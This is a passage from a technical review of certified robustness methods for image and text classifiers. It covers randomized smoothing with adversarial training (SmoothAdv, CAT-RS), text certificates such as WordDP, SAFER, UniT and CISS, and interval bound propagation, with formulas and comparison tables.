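can alter the prediction. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and the length of a change is the square root of the summed squares of the changes in pixel values. With two classes and σ = 0.5, a share of 0.85 certifies a radius of 0.52 and a share of 0.95 a radius of 0.82. So a higher score always extends the guarantee, whereas WordDP has a single threshold.

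To attack the average, SmoothAdv needs the gradient of its negative logarithm. Nobody can compute the average over all possible noise exactly, so Salman and colleagues replace it with the average over *m* random draws $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_m$:

$$\nabla_{x'}\Big(-\log\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_y(x'+\delta_i)\Big)=-\frac{\sum_i\nabla_{x'}\,p_y(x'+\delta_i)}{\sum_i p_y(x'+\delta_i)}.$$

The attack divides every noisy copy's gradient by the same denominator. If it averaged the separate losses instead, it would divide each copy's gradient by that copy's own score, and the gradient of a copy scoring 0.01 would get 97 times the weight of one scoring 0.97. The attack would then concentrate on copies that the network already misclassifies and give little weight to those that keep the average score high. Cohen and colleagues had tried such an attack and found it ineffective.

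Taking the logarithm of an estimated average makes the estimate biased, but the bias shrinks as *m* grows. An unbiased alternative that doesn't need the network's gradient was a weak attack, probably because its estimates vary too much. With a single noisy copy, SmoothAdv was weaker than an ordinary attack on the base model. It improved with more copies, up to about 128.

During training, SmoothAdv takes one to ten attack steps on each image, using the loss of the network's average prediction over one to eight noisy copies. It reuses the same noise at every step to keep the search stable. It then adds that noise to the attacked image and trains the network on each noisy copy separately, averaging the losses for the update.

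Salman and colleagues leave the certification method unchanged and attribute their gains to better base classifiers. They also tried ordinary adversarial training of the base model, with and without added noise, but both versions had lower certified accuracy overall than SmoothAdv.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, clean accuracy depended heavily on how far the attack could move the image. The SmoothAdv runs used two attack steps and eight noisy copies of each image.

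| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified at radius 0.25 (%) | Certified at radius 0.5 (%) | Certified at radius 0.75 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | 75 | 60 | 43 | 27 |
| SmoothAdv, attack limit 0.25 | 81 | 67 | 52 | 40 |
| SmoothAdv, attack limit 1.0 | 73 | 65 | 56 | 46 |
| SmoothAdv, attack limit 2.0 | 61 | 56 | 51 | 45 |

A mild attack raised clean accuracy by six points and certified accuracy by even more. The strongest attack lowered clean accuracy by 14 points and was worse than the limit of 1.0 at every radius. The number of noisy copies mattered too. With a limit of 1.0 and one copy instead of eight, clean accuracy was 64% instead of 73%. (A run with a limit of 0.5 and eight copies ended at 10%, which is guessing among ten classes, so training can also fail outright.)

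The attack may not account for all six points. Eight copies give the network more noisy images to learn from at each update, and Salman and colleagues also trained for a different number of epochs than the noise-only baseline.

On ImageNet they kept the number of epochs the same, and clean accuracy fell. For each radius they compared the best model from each kind of training:

| Radius | Noise only: clean (%) | Noise only: certified (%) | SmoothAdv: clean (%) | SmoothAdv: certified (%) |
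|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 | 49 | 65 | 56 |
| 1.0 | 57 | 37 | 55 | 45 |
| 2.0 | 44 | 19 | 42 | 28 |
| 3.5 | 44 | 9 | 35 | 17 |

In the same comparison on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fared much better, rising from 77% to 85% at a radius of 0.25 while certified accuracy rose from 61% to 73%. But the SmoothAdv model apparently used σ = 0.12, about half the noise of the model it beat. This suggests that adversarial training can recover clean accuracy indirectly. It makes the votes more lopsided, so the defender can reach the same certified accuracy with less noise, which does less harm to ordinary inputs. Pre-training on ImageNet and adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised clean accuracy further, to 91%, and certified accuracy to 81%.

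### Later methods for images

Several methods published after SmoothAdv (2019) keep more clean accuracy. Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022) compared some of them in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, using the same noise level for all methods on each dataset (σ = 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and σ = 1.0 for ImageNet). For CIFAR-10, they chose each earlier method's settings to maximise average certified radius, not clean accuracy.

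| Training | CIFAR-10, clean (%) | CIFAR-10, certified at 0.5 (%) | ImageNet, clean (%) | ImageNet, certified at 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | 76.6 | 42.2 | 44 | 19 |
| SmoothAdv | 73.4 | 57.0 | 40 | 27 |
| MACER | 79.5 | 55.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Consistency | 75.8 | 58.1 | 41 | 24 |
| SmoothMix | 77.1 | 57.9 | 40 | 26 |
| CAT-RS | 76.3 | 58.8 | 44 | 27 |

MACER, which uses no adversarial training, had the highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its loss includes a term that directly enlarges the certified radius. Consistency also trains without an attack, and penalises differences between the scores of an image's noisy copies. SmoothMix trains on blends of clean and attacked images. MACER's lead on CIFAR-10 disappears with more noise. At σ = 1.0, *SmoothMix* (2021) reports 45.1% clean accuracy for its method and 41.4% for MACER, with fairly similar certified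 accuracy. In Jeong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, no method matched the clean accuracy of noise-only training at σ = 0.5 or σ = 1.0, so the gains in clean accuracy are confined to the lowest noise level.

CAT-RS, the method of Jeong and colleagues, attacks noisy copies individually but tries to avoid training on those the network should misclassify. They argue that the network could get some copies right only by memorising the noise. CAT-RS makes four noisy copies of each training image and counts how many the network classifies correctly. It then draws a number *K* from a binomial distribution with four trials, using the share of correct copies as the success probability. It trains only on the *K* copies with the lowest loss, or on one copy if *K* is zero. If *K* is four, it also attacks the noise in each copy and trains on the worst result. An image with all four copies correct is always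 attacked. With three correct, the chance of an attack is $0.75^4$, or 32%, and with two it is 6%.

On ImageNet, CAT-RS matched the clean accuracy of noise-only training and the certified accuracy of SmoothAdv at a radius of 2.0. The test used 500 images, so its four-point lead over SmoothAdv in clean accuracy amounts to 20 images. CAT-RS's selective training may suit text well, because a random rewording can remove the one word that determined the label.

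*Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) introduced another successor, AdvMacer. It takes the same compute to train as SmoothAdv, and the paper reports higher clean accuracy and a higher average certified radius on CIFAR-10 at every noise level.

More recently, Hedayatnia and colleagues attacked the noise in a system that cleans up each noisy image before classifying it. The cleaning is imperfect, so they searched for noise that made the resulting errors as harmful as possible. Compared with training on random noise, training with one attack step raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 76% to 79%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 68% to 74%. They tested only 100 images, so the gain in clean accuracy is three images. On CIFAR-10, the best models for a radius of 0.25 had the same certified accuracy, 69.6%, but clean accuracy was 75.2% with attack training and 79.0%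 with random noise.

### An algorithm for WordDP

The algorithm below adapts SmoothAdv to WordDP. It is a construction, not a tested method.

1. Train the base model on ordinary text and then on random rewordings, as Wang and colleagues do.
2. For a training text *x* with label *y*, start with *x′* = *x*. Draw *m* rewordings of *x′*, run the base model on *x′* and on each rewording, and compute the weighted average $g_y(x')$.
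3. Use the gradient of $J=-\log g_y(x')$ to estimate how much each allowed swap would raise the loss.
4. Compute the actual average for the *c* most promising swaps, reusing the same random choices, and keep the swap that lowers $g_y$ most. Never go beyond *L* swaps from *x*, and stop if no swap lowers the average.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to *T* times, and call the result $\hat{x}$.
6. Update the base model to lower $-\log g_y(\hat{x})-\lambda\log g_y(x)$, where λ sets the importance of clean text.

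After training, the defender freezes the model and certifies new texts with fresh samples and WordDP's usual condition.

Steps 3 and 4 replace SmoothAdv's gradient step, which would shift the word vectors to points that match no word. If $v_i$ is the vector of the *i*-th word and $v_s$ that of a synonym, the estimated effect of the swap is

$$(v_s-v_i)\cdot\nabla_{v_i}J.$$

The gradient adds up the effects on *x′* and on all the rewordings that keep the *i*-th word. The estimate is accurate only for small moves, and a swap is not small, so step 4 checks the best candidates by running the model. The clean term in step 6 uses the average $g_y(x)$ rather than the base model's score $p_y(x)$, because the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy depends on the average.

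The checks take a lot of computation. With *T* = 5, *c* = 5 and *m* = 8, the search computes up to six averages in each of five rounds, and each average takes nine runs of the network, for a total of up to 270 runs. The update adds another 18. By comparison, Wang and colleagues' training needs one run per text.

WordDP has another complication that SmoothAdv lacks. Gaussian noise is the same whatever the network has learned, but WordDP weights each rewording by how close its scores are to those of the input, and the base model produces both sets of scores. Every update to the model therefore changes the weights as well. If $a_k$ is the share of the total weight that rewording $z_k$ receives, the gradient of the average is

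$$\nabla g_y=\sum_k a_k\nabla p_y(z_k)+\sum_k a_k\big(p_y(z_k)-g_y\big)\nabla\log w_k.$$

The first sum comes from changes in the rewordings' scores, and the second from moving weight towards rewordings that score above the average. A model could therefore raise the average slightly without classifying any rewording better. To prevent this, a trainer can hold the weights fixed during each update and recompute them afterwards.

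The formula also shows that an attack can do little to the average when WordDP's certificate is sound. With a shared candidate set, the sampled rewordings stay the same whatever the attacker does to *x′*, so the first sum disappears from the attacker's gradient and only the weights can change. In the earlier invented example, the review's four rewordings scored 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.40, with a weighted average of 0.758 at ε = 1. If an attack lowers the base model's score on the review itself from 0.90 to 0.30, the weighted average over the same rewordings falls only to 0.688.

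So in the sound case, the algorithm would probably gain little over training on random rewordings and would need far more computation. Attacking the individual rewordings looks more promising, because every training sentence can belong to the shared set and the search moves from typical members towards harder ones. Attacking the base model also trains on members of the shared set, but it picks the worst sentences, which the smoothed classifier hardly ever draws from a set of perhaps $10^{31}$. Training on them helps the average only if the model generalises from them to ordinary rewordings.

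The attack on the average has more ways to change the result in SAFER, because swapping a word can change the set from which its replacements are sampled. SAFER counts votes without weights, so the algorithm needs only the first sum and uses scores in place of votes during training.

### Privacy noise as training data

WordDP uses ideas from differential privacy when it classifies a text. In 2021, Xu, Feyisetan and colleagues, in *Density-Aware Differentially Private Textual Perturbations Using Truncated Gumbel Noise*, used privacy noise to produce training examples instead. Their method satisfies metric differential privacy, in which the guarantee depends on how far apart two inputs are. If *M* is the random replacement of a word and *d*(*x*, *x′*) the distance between the vectors of two words, then for every possible output *r*

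$$P[M(x)=r]\le e^{\varepsilon\,d(x,x')}\,P[M(x')=r].$$

Two words with similar vectors must have similar chances of producing any given replacement, while distant words may behave quite differently.

For each word, the method draws a random number *k*, which averages about the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, or 12 for the 145,901 words in Xu and colleagues' IMDB data. It takes the *k* words nearest to the original, counting the original itself, adds noise from a truncated Gumbel distribution to their distances, and picks the word with the smallest noisy distance. Xu and colleagues made four altered copies of each training text this way, kept the original label, and retrained the network on the enlarged set.

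They call the copies adversarial examples, but the method chooses words without using the classifier or trying to raise its loss. Only the attack they used for testing searches for swaps that mislead the model. Their training is therefore closer to Wang and colleagues' training on random rewordings than to strict adversarial training.

At a moderate noise level, a convolutional network trained on the copies had 89.0% clean accuracy on 1,000 IMDB reviews and 88.8% accuracy under attack. The same network trained with interval bounds, a certified defence, scored 81.0% and 80.8%. Training on the copies therefore gave clean accuracy eight points higher than that defence, but it seems to have only preserved ordinary accuracy, since Jia and colleagues' normally trained network also reached 89%.

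The robustness result is less convincing because the attack drew its words from the same random method as the training copies, while the interval-bound model had trained against a different list of synonyms. The attack also hardly affected either model at this noise level. With an older noise method based on the Laplace distribution, the ranking under attack could reverse. At one setting, the interval-bound model scored 68.3% and the model trained on noisy copies scored 17.7%.

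Xu and colleagues run the finished classifier once on each text, with no noise or averaging, so their privacy guarantee does not certify its predictions. Averaging over their noise at prediction time would not help much, at least with the bound they prove. That bound requires ε to exceed $2(1+\ln|W|)/\Delta_0$, where |*W*| is the vocabulary size and $\Delta_0$ is the smallest distance between two words. The distance *d* between two swapped words is at least $\Delta_0$, so with 145,901 words, ε*d* is above 25 for a single swap. To certify a prediction against that swap, the argument behind PixelDP would require the top class's average score to be more than $e^{50}$ times the runner-up's.

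## Experiments with adversarial losses under text certificates

*UniT* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing Wang's proposal, though it uses SAFER's certificate instead of WordDP's. It trained BERT with four losses, two of them adversarial, and measured how many texts SAFER could certify after training with each. (Its lead author, Muchao Ye, is not the Mao Ye who led the work on SAFER.) *UniT* also tested a certificate based on Gaussian noise, but without adversarial training.

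### Four losses under SAFER's certificate

The baseline was SAFER's own training method, which rewords each training text at random and minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y(x')$, on the reworded text $x'$. The rewordings are rough. In an example from the UniT paper's appendix, "last night" becomes "last nuit", "our emotions" becomes "unser emotions" and "women" becomes "daughter".

The PGD loss is the cross-entropy on an attacked input. TRADES keeps the cross-entropy on the clean input and adds a penalty if an attack can change the scores:

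$$-\log p_y(x)+\lambda\,\max_{x'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two lists of class scores differ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Ye, Yin and colleagues do not specify how many steps the two attacks took, how far they could move the input, or whether they started from the original text or a random rewording. The fourth loss is UniT's own.

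For every test text, SAFER voted over 5,000 rewordings at 99% confidence. These are the certified accuracies, in per cent (Yelp is a set of positive and negative restaurant reviews):

| Training loss | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (SAFER) | 85.36 | 91.65 | 97.19 | 93.78 |
| PGD | 87.52 | 90.28 | 97.86 | 93.98 |
| TRADES | 86.80 | 90.44 | 97.56 | 93.96 |
| UniT | 89.04 | 93.02 | 97.87 | 94.31 |

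Both adversarial losses raised certified accuracy on three datasets and lowered it on SST-2. If the researchers used all 1,821 sentences in the SST-2 test set, the drop was 25 certified sentences with PGD and 22 with TRADES. In earlier tests by Xu, Li and colleagues, PGD also hurt BERT's performance on SST-2, perhaps because attacks can more easily change the meaning of the dataset's short sentences.

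The gains on IMDB are not much larger. Out of 1,250 random test reviews, PGD certified 27 more than cross-entropy did, TRADES 18 more and UniT's loss 46 more. At that sample size, each certified accuracy is uncertain by about one percentage point.

The SAFER baseline may also have been weak. Ye, Gong and Liu reported a certified accuracy of 87.35% for SAFER with BERT on IMDB, two points more than it scored in the UniT experiments. They trained only BERT's top layer on the reworded reviews, whereas Ye, Yin and colleagues describe fine-tuning the pre-trained model for three epochs. PGD's advantage over SAFER falls from 2.16 points to 0.17, or about two reviews, if the published figure is used instead.

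### The terms of UniT's loss

BERT condenses a text into a list of 768 numbers, its representation, and a final layer turns that list into a raw score for each class. UniT's loss treats these two stages separately. If *z* is the representation of the original text and *z′* that of the altered text, the loss is

$$-\log p_y(x')+\beta\,\max\big(\lVert z'-z\rVert-\alpha\max(M,0),\;\xi\big).$$

The first term is the same cross-entropy that SAFER uses. The distance $\lVert z'-z\rVert$ penalises the network if rewording a text changes the text's representation. *M* is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, computed after adding a little Gaussian noise to *z*, and a larger *M* reduces the penalty. If the network misclassifies the text, *M* is negative and the inner maximum replaces it with zero, so the cross-entropy term has to correct the mistake.

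The constant ξ keeps training from increasing stability beyond what is useful. Ye, Yin and colleagues set α = 0.7, β = 1 and ξ = 0.6. If a review has a lead of 2, its rewordings may move the representation by up to 0.6 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.0 without increasing the penalty. A rewording that moves it by 2.5 gives a penalty of 1.1, which training can reduce by shrinking the distance or increasing the lead.

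When UniT's loss is used with SAFER, the altered text is a random rewording, chosen without searching for the worst one. This loss did best in the comparison, but it is therefore not adversarial training, although it resembles TRADES in penalising the difference between the original and altered texts. It takes about twice as much computation as cross-entropy, roughly the same as single-step PGD.

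To find out which terms mattered, Ye, Yin and colleagues trained BERT on IMDB with some of them missing:

| Terms in the loss | Certified accuracy (%) | Reported clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 85.36 | 86.03 |
| With a penalty on changes in the raw class scores | 86.64 | 86.36 |
| With the distance term | 88.08 | 87.62 |
| With the lead term | 85.92 | 87.42 |
| With both the distance and lead terms | 89.04 | 87.87 |

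Most of the gain in certified accuracy came from the distance term. With the full loss, a rewording moved the representation by 0.38 on average, compared with 1.75 after cross-entropy training. The average change in the lead was small either way, but the variance of that change fell from 0.877 to 0.282. This matters for SAFER because a rewording that causes an unusually large drop in the lead can add a vote for the wrong label.

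The 89.04% is probably slightly inflated. The appendix gives IMDB results for 16 combinations of α, β, ξ and the noise level, and the chosen combination ties for the best. Ye, Yin and colleagues do not mention using a separate set of reviews to choose it. Six of the 16 combinations scored below PGD's 87.52%, and it is unclear whether PGD's settings were tuned similarly.

### What happened to clean accuracy

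In three rows of the last table, certified accuracy is higher than clean accuracy, which is impossible if both are measured for the same classifier on the same reviews. Ye, Yin and colleagues define certified accuracy as clean accuracy multiplied by the certified ratio, so a certified accuracy of 89.04% with a clean accuracy of 87.87% would require a ratio of 101.3%.

The clean and certified figures almost certainly come from different reviews. Every certified figure in the table is a whole number of reviews out of 1,250, the sample size that Ye, Gong and Liu used. For example, 89.04% is 1,113 reviews. But a clean accuracy of 87.87% would be 1,098.4 reviews, so the clean figures must come from another set, perhaps the full 25,000 test reviews. If the 1,250 reviews were slightly easier than average, certified accuracy could be higher than clean accuracy.

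A second possibility is that the clean figures describe the base model, which classifies each review once, while the certified figures describe the smoothed classifier. The smoothed classifier's voting can correct some of the base model's mistakes, so its certified accuracy can exceed the base model's clean accuracy even on the same reviews. The paper does not make clear which classifier the clean figures describe.

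Either way, the clean figures can be compared with one another. UniT's loss raised clean accuracy from 86.03% to 87.87%, a gain of 1.84 points, or 460 reviews if the test used all 25,000. Certified accuracy rose by 3.68 points. About half of this certified gain probably came from reviews the model had previously misclassified, and the other half from certifying reviews it already classified correctly.

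Ordinary BERT has a clean accuracy of 91% to 92% on IMDB. Training on SAFER's rewordings therefore lowered clean accuracy by about five or six points, and UniT's loss function recovered roughly a third of that drop.

For PGD and TRADES, the only clean figures come from a separate test with the TextBugger attack, on 1,000 random texts from each dataset. Each cell gives accuracy on the clean texts and then under attack, in per cent:

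| Training loss | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.1, 62.0 | 91.5, 87.6 | 96.9, 92.4 | 93.7, 85.5 |
| TRADES | 84.8, 57.8 | 91.7, 86.3 | 97.0, 91.9 | 94.3, 84.4 |
| UniT | 86.9, 72.7 | 93.3, 89.8 | 98.4, 96.9 | 92.9, 87.6 |

This test has no cross-entropy result, so it does not directly show whether adversarial training recovered any clean accuracy. UniT's loss appears in both tests, which allows a rough estimate for IMDB. PGD scored 0.2 points above UniT's loss here, and UniT's loss scored 1.84 points above cross-entropy in the other test, so PGD would score about two points above cross-entropy. The same calculation puts TRADES 0.3 points below cross-entropy. Both estimates could easily be off by a point or more because they combine results from different reviews.

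Adversarial training shows no sign of improving clean accuracy on SST-2. Cross-entropy training had a certified accuracy of 91.65%, so its smoothed classifier's clean accuracy on the same sentences must have been at least that high. PGD and TRADES scored 91.5% and 91.7% on their 1,000 clean sentences.

After PGD training, SAFER certified 87.52% of the IMDB reviews, but the model classified only 62.0% correctly under the TextBugger attack. Accuracy under attack can fall below the certified figure because the certificate does not cover TextBugger's typing errors, which are not on SAFER's synonym list. The attack may also have targeted the base model without SAFER's voting, in which case the certificate would not apply at all.

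### Gaussian noise in place of rewordings

UniT's other certificate builds on CISS (Causal Intervention by Semantic Smoothing), which Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*. They start from the idea that a classifier learns misleading clues. For example, if professional critics use more jargon and write harsher reviews, a network may treat jargon as evidence of a bad film, and an attacker can exploit this by adding jargon to a positive review.

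CISS blurs such clues with Gaussian noise. A small convolutional encoder first turns the text into a vector. Interval bounds on the encoder give an upper limit *D* on how far any allowed set of swaps can move this vector. CISS then adds noise to the vector many times, classifies each noisy copy with BERT and counts the votes. The same formula used for images converts the vote shares into a radius *R* within which the label cannot change. If *D* is at most *R*, no allowed set of swaps can change the label.

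Zhao and colleagues apply interval bounds only to the encoder because the bounds widen with every layer and become useless for a network as deep as BERT. Their training loss is

$$-\log p_y\big(s(x)+\delta\big)+\gamma\max(0,\;D-R+m),$$

where *s*(*x*) is the encoder's output, δ is the noise, γ = 4 and *m* = 1. A review with *D* = 1.5 and *R* = 2.0 is already certifiable but still incurs a penalty, because training aims for a radius at least 1 larger than the distance.

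The amount of noise hardly affects CISS's certified accuracy on Yelp, which stayed between 90.1% and 90.5% when Zhao and colleagues varied the noise's standard deviation from 0.5 to 4. More noise obscures more of an image, whereas CISS's encoder can adapt by spreading its points further apart.

CISS had a certified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp, compared with 69.20% and 80.63% for SAFER. An attack that searched for the worst synonym swaps left CISS with 78.29% accuracy on IMDB, so its true robust accuracy there is between 76.45% and 78.29%. SAFER's 69.20% is far below the 87.35% its developers reported because Zhao and colleagues used Jia and colleagues' larger synonym list, with no language model to remove implausible swaps. Certified accuracies under the two lists are not comparable.

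Ye, Yin and colleagues removed the encoder and added the noise directly to BERT's word vectors. The largest possible movement then has an exact formula, because the attacker can choose each word's replacement independently:

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_i\max_{w\in S_{x_i}}\lVert u(x_i)-u(w)\rVert^2}.$$

Here *u* gives a word's vector and $S_{x_i}$ is the list of options for the *i*-th word. If a review has 100 replaceable words and each can move by 0.30, *D* is 3.0. UniT draws 9,000 noisy copies at 99.9% confidence, so even a unanimous vote gives a radius of at most about 3.17 times the noise's standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 1, this review could get a certificate, but it could not if each word could move by 0.35, because *D* would be 3.5. Since *D* depends only on the word vectors, training can reduce it only by moving synonyms closer together, which makes them harder to tell apart.

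The certified ratio in the next two tables is the share of correctly classified texts that have a certificate. Dividing certified accuracy by this ratio gives clean accuracy:

| Method and loss | Yelp: certified (%) | Yelp: ratio (%) | Yelp: clean (%) | AG News: certified (%) | AG News: ratio (%) | AG News: clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISS, cross-entropy | 88.60 | 94.37 | 93.9 | 82.47 | 94.48 | 87.3 |
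| CISS, UniT's loss | 89.22 | 95.15 | 93.8 | 82.93 | 94.86 | 87.4 |
| UniT | 91.24 | 97.21 | 93.9 | 84.32 | 98.71 | 85.4 |

Changing the loss in CISS left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Removing the encoder did not change it on Yelp but lowered it by two points on AG News. Certified accuracy on AG News still rose, because nearly every correct prediction now had a certificate. Undefended BERT scores about 94.5% on AG News, so the noise lowered clean accuracy there by seven to nine points. Under SAFER's certificate and smaller synonym list, cross-entropy training reached a certified accuracy of 93.78% on AG News, so clean accuracy probably fell by less than a point.

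Like SAFER, CISS did worse in these tests than in its developers' own. It scored 88.60% on Yelp instead of 90.58%, perhaps partly because these tests used 9,000 noisy copies instead of 30,000. Ye, Yin and colleagues also found that CISS's training worked only with more than 100,000 training texts, although Zhao and colleagues had trained it on 25,000 IMDB reviews.

Ye, Yin and colleagues showed the trade-off on Yelp by changing the penalty on *D*. The strict version replaces the distance each coordinate can move with the largest such distance, and the relaxed version replaces it with the smallest. For four coordinates that can move by 1, 2, 2 and 4, *D* is 5, the strict version uses 8 and the relaxed version uses 2.

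| Method | Penalty | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified ratio (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISS | relaxed | 96.34 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| CISS | original | 93.88 | 94.38 | 88.60 |
| CISS | strict | 89.57 | 99.56 | 89.18 |
| UniT | relaxed | 96.72 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| UniT | original | 93.86 | 97.21 | 91.24 |
| UniT | strict | 90.37 | 99.15 | 89.60 |

Replacing the relaxed penalty with the original one lowers clean accuracy by two to three points, and nearly all the correct predictions are then certified. The strict penalty lowers clean accuracy by roughly another four points and adds few certificates. In CISS it still raises certified accuracy slightly, an increase that Ye, Yin and colleagues attribute to loose interval bounds. In UniT it lowers certified accuracy, so a defender would have no reason to use it.

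These experiments did not include PGD or TRADES, so the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy is unmeasured for text with Gaussian noise. However, SmoothAdv already provides a suitable attack for images.

### No direct test of WordDP

Ye, Yin and colleagues group WordDP with SAFER, since both train on reworded texts, but they left WordDP out of their comparison because its code was unavailable. No published experiment appears to have tested Wang's 2022 proposal to improve WordDP with adversarial training.

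The SAFER results are the best available guide to how adversarial training would affect WordDP, because WordDP is also close to a plain average over random rewordings when it can certify a prediction. But WordDP averages scores while SAFER counts votes, so raising a rewording's score for the correct label from 0.6 to 0.9 increases WordDP's average without changing SAFER's vote. Adversarial training could therefore affect the two certificates differently.

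More recent comparisons treat adversarial training and certified defences as competitors. Bouri and Saoud cite WordDP but do not test it. Their own method, GBM (Growth Bound Matrices), adds a penalty on how steeply a network's output can change with each input number. Bouri and colleagues extended it in 2026 with S-GBT, which also penalises how quickly that steepness changes, and again did not test WordDP. Both papers include two forms of adversarial training. ATFL trains on sentences with real word swaps, and ASCC on the worst mixture of synonyms' vectors. These are results for a convolutional network on IMDB and on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions in ten topics:

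| Training | IMDB, clean (%) | IMDB, PWWS attack (%) | Yahoo!, clean (%) | Yahoo!, PWWS attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7 | 0.6 | 72.6 | 6.8 |
| ATFL | 85.0 | 63.6 | 72.5 | 62.5 |
| ASCC | 84.8 | 74.0 | 69.0 | 58.4 |
| GBM | 90.2 | 76.3 | 72.8 | 66.2 |
| S-GBT | 79.4 | 80.3 | 63.3 | 88.6 |

Both adversarial methods lowered clean accuracy on IMDB by almost five points, while GBM did not lower it. S-GBT lowered it by about ten points on IMDB and nine on Yahoo! Answers. S-GBT's accuracy under attack can exceed its clean accuracy because Bouri and colleagues attacked only texts that the network had classified correctly. Over all IMDB reviews, S-GBT's accuracy under PWWS would be about 0.794 × 0.803, or 64%. GBM's would be at least 69% by the same calculation, so GBM, the older method, did better overall in this case. The reported accuracies under attack are empirical and cover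 three particular attacks, although Bouri and colleagues describe their improvement as one in "certified robust accuracy".

Bouri and Saoud's comparison with BERT on IMDB shows why combining adversarial training with a certified defence would be attractive. Text-CRS had 91.5% clean accuracy and 84.4% under TextFooler, while FreeLB++ was 1.7 points better on clean text but 39.1 points worse under TextFooler. Some of the other figures are hard to reconcile with earlier work. For example, SAFER scored 9.5% under TextFooler, compared with 39.5% in Li and colleagues' benchmark. Neither Bouri and Saoud nor Bouri and colleagues tried using FreeLB++ to train the base model of a certified defence.

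## Combining adversarial training with interval bounds

SAFER and WordDP compute their certificates by sampling the finished model, so training does not use them. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a bound on the worst-case output, and training can lower that bound directly or combine it with an adversarial loss. On images, such combinations have recovered more than ten percentage points of the clean accuracy lost to IBP.

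### From a synonym list to a certificate

For each word of a text, IBP takes the vectors of the word and its listed synonyms and records the lowest and highest value in every coordinate. These limits form a box that contains all the vectors. If a layer computes $Wz+b$ and its input box has centre *c* and half-widths *r*, the output box has

$$\text{centre } Wc+b,\qquad \text{half-widths } |W|\,r,$$

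where |*W*| is the matrix of absolute weights. An activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), simply acts on both ends of each interval. After the last layer, IBP compares the lowest possible score of the correct label with the highest possible score of every other label. If the correct label still wins, no combination of swaps can change the prediction.

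In an invented example, a review has one replaceable word, "good", with the vector (2, 1). Its synonyms are "fine" at (1, 2) and "great" at (3, 0). The box around these vectors runs from 1 to 3 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 2 in the second, so its centre is (2, 1) and both half-widths are 1. A one-layer network computes the margin of "positive" over "negative" as $v_1+v_2-2$. The output interval has centre 1 and half-width 2, so it runs from −1 to 3, and the review can't be certified because the lower bound is negative. Yet the margin is 1 for all three words. The value −1 comes from the corner (1, 0), which matches no word.

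Training uses the worst output as if it were real. Jia and colleagues minimise

$$(1-\kappa)\,\ell(\theta,x,y)+\kappa\,\bar\ell(\theta,x,y),$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the loss at the worst output and κ was 0.8 for film reviews. In the example, the ordinary loss is 0.31 and the worst-case loss is 1.31, so most of the pressure on the network comes from a point that no attacker can reach.

The network can learn to use the vectors differently. If it computed the margin as $v_1-0.5$, the interval would run from 0.5 to 2.5, exactly the range over the three words. To make this easier, Jia and colleagues add a learned transformation of the word vectors before IBP computes the boxes. Without this transformation, none of their convolutional networks exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on IMDB development reviews, compared with 72.5% for the full method.

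### Why loose bounds lower clean accuracy

More layers make the bound looser, because IBP ignores how a layer's inputs depend on one another. Suppose two hidden units both equal *x*, and *x* lies between 1 and 3. Their difference is always 0, but IBP allows one unit to be 1 while the other is 3, so it returns an interval from −2 to 2. For two linear layers, IBP's half-widths are $|W_2||W_1|r$ and the true ones are $|W_2W_1|r$. These are equal only if an input's effects along different paths never cancel. To keep the bound small, training has to avoid such cancellations or shrink the weights, and both restrict what the network can compute.

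*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) defines "tightness" as the width of the narrowest possible output box divided by the width of IBP's box. On CIFAR-10, IBP training raised tightness as high as 0.98 when the allowed changes were large. A later method, SABR, reached 57.7% certified accuracy and 75.6% clean accuracy with a tightness of only 0.182, so a network can be certifiable even when it is far from perfectly tight.

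IBP training over-regularised Jia and colleagues' text classifier: the training loss constrained the network so much that it could not fit even its training data. The network classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, whereas the normally trained network classified 89% of test reviews correctly. Making the IBP-trained network deeper or wider did not help.

### The first results on text

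Jia and colleagues tested IBP on IMDB with a convolutional network and on SNLI with a simpler model that sums word vectors. "Under attack" means attacked by a genetic algorithm that repeatedly combines promising swaps.

| Training | IMDB: clean (%) | IMDB: under attack (%) | IMDB: certified (%) | SNLI: clean (%) | SNLI: under attack (%) | SNLI: certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 83 | 40.5 | 2.3 |
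| Random rewordings added | not given | 35.2 | 0.3 | not given | 68.5 | 7.7 |
| IBP | 81 | 75.0 | 74.2 | 79 | 75.0 | 72.7 |

Under attack, the model trained on random rewordings was 6.5 points less accurate than the IBP model on SNLI and about 40 points less accurate on IMDB. On SNLI the attacker may change only one short sentence, so a few samples cover more of the possible rewordings. IBP lowered clean accuracy by four points on SNLI, half as much as on IMDB.

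This comparison has no adversarial training. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, included it, and they also limited the attacker to *L* swaps. Boxes around individual words cannot express such a limit, because they let every word change at once. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues instead list every sentence $p_m$ that is one swap away from *x* and stretch each change *L* times:

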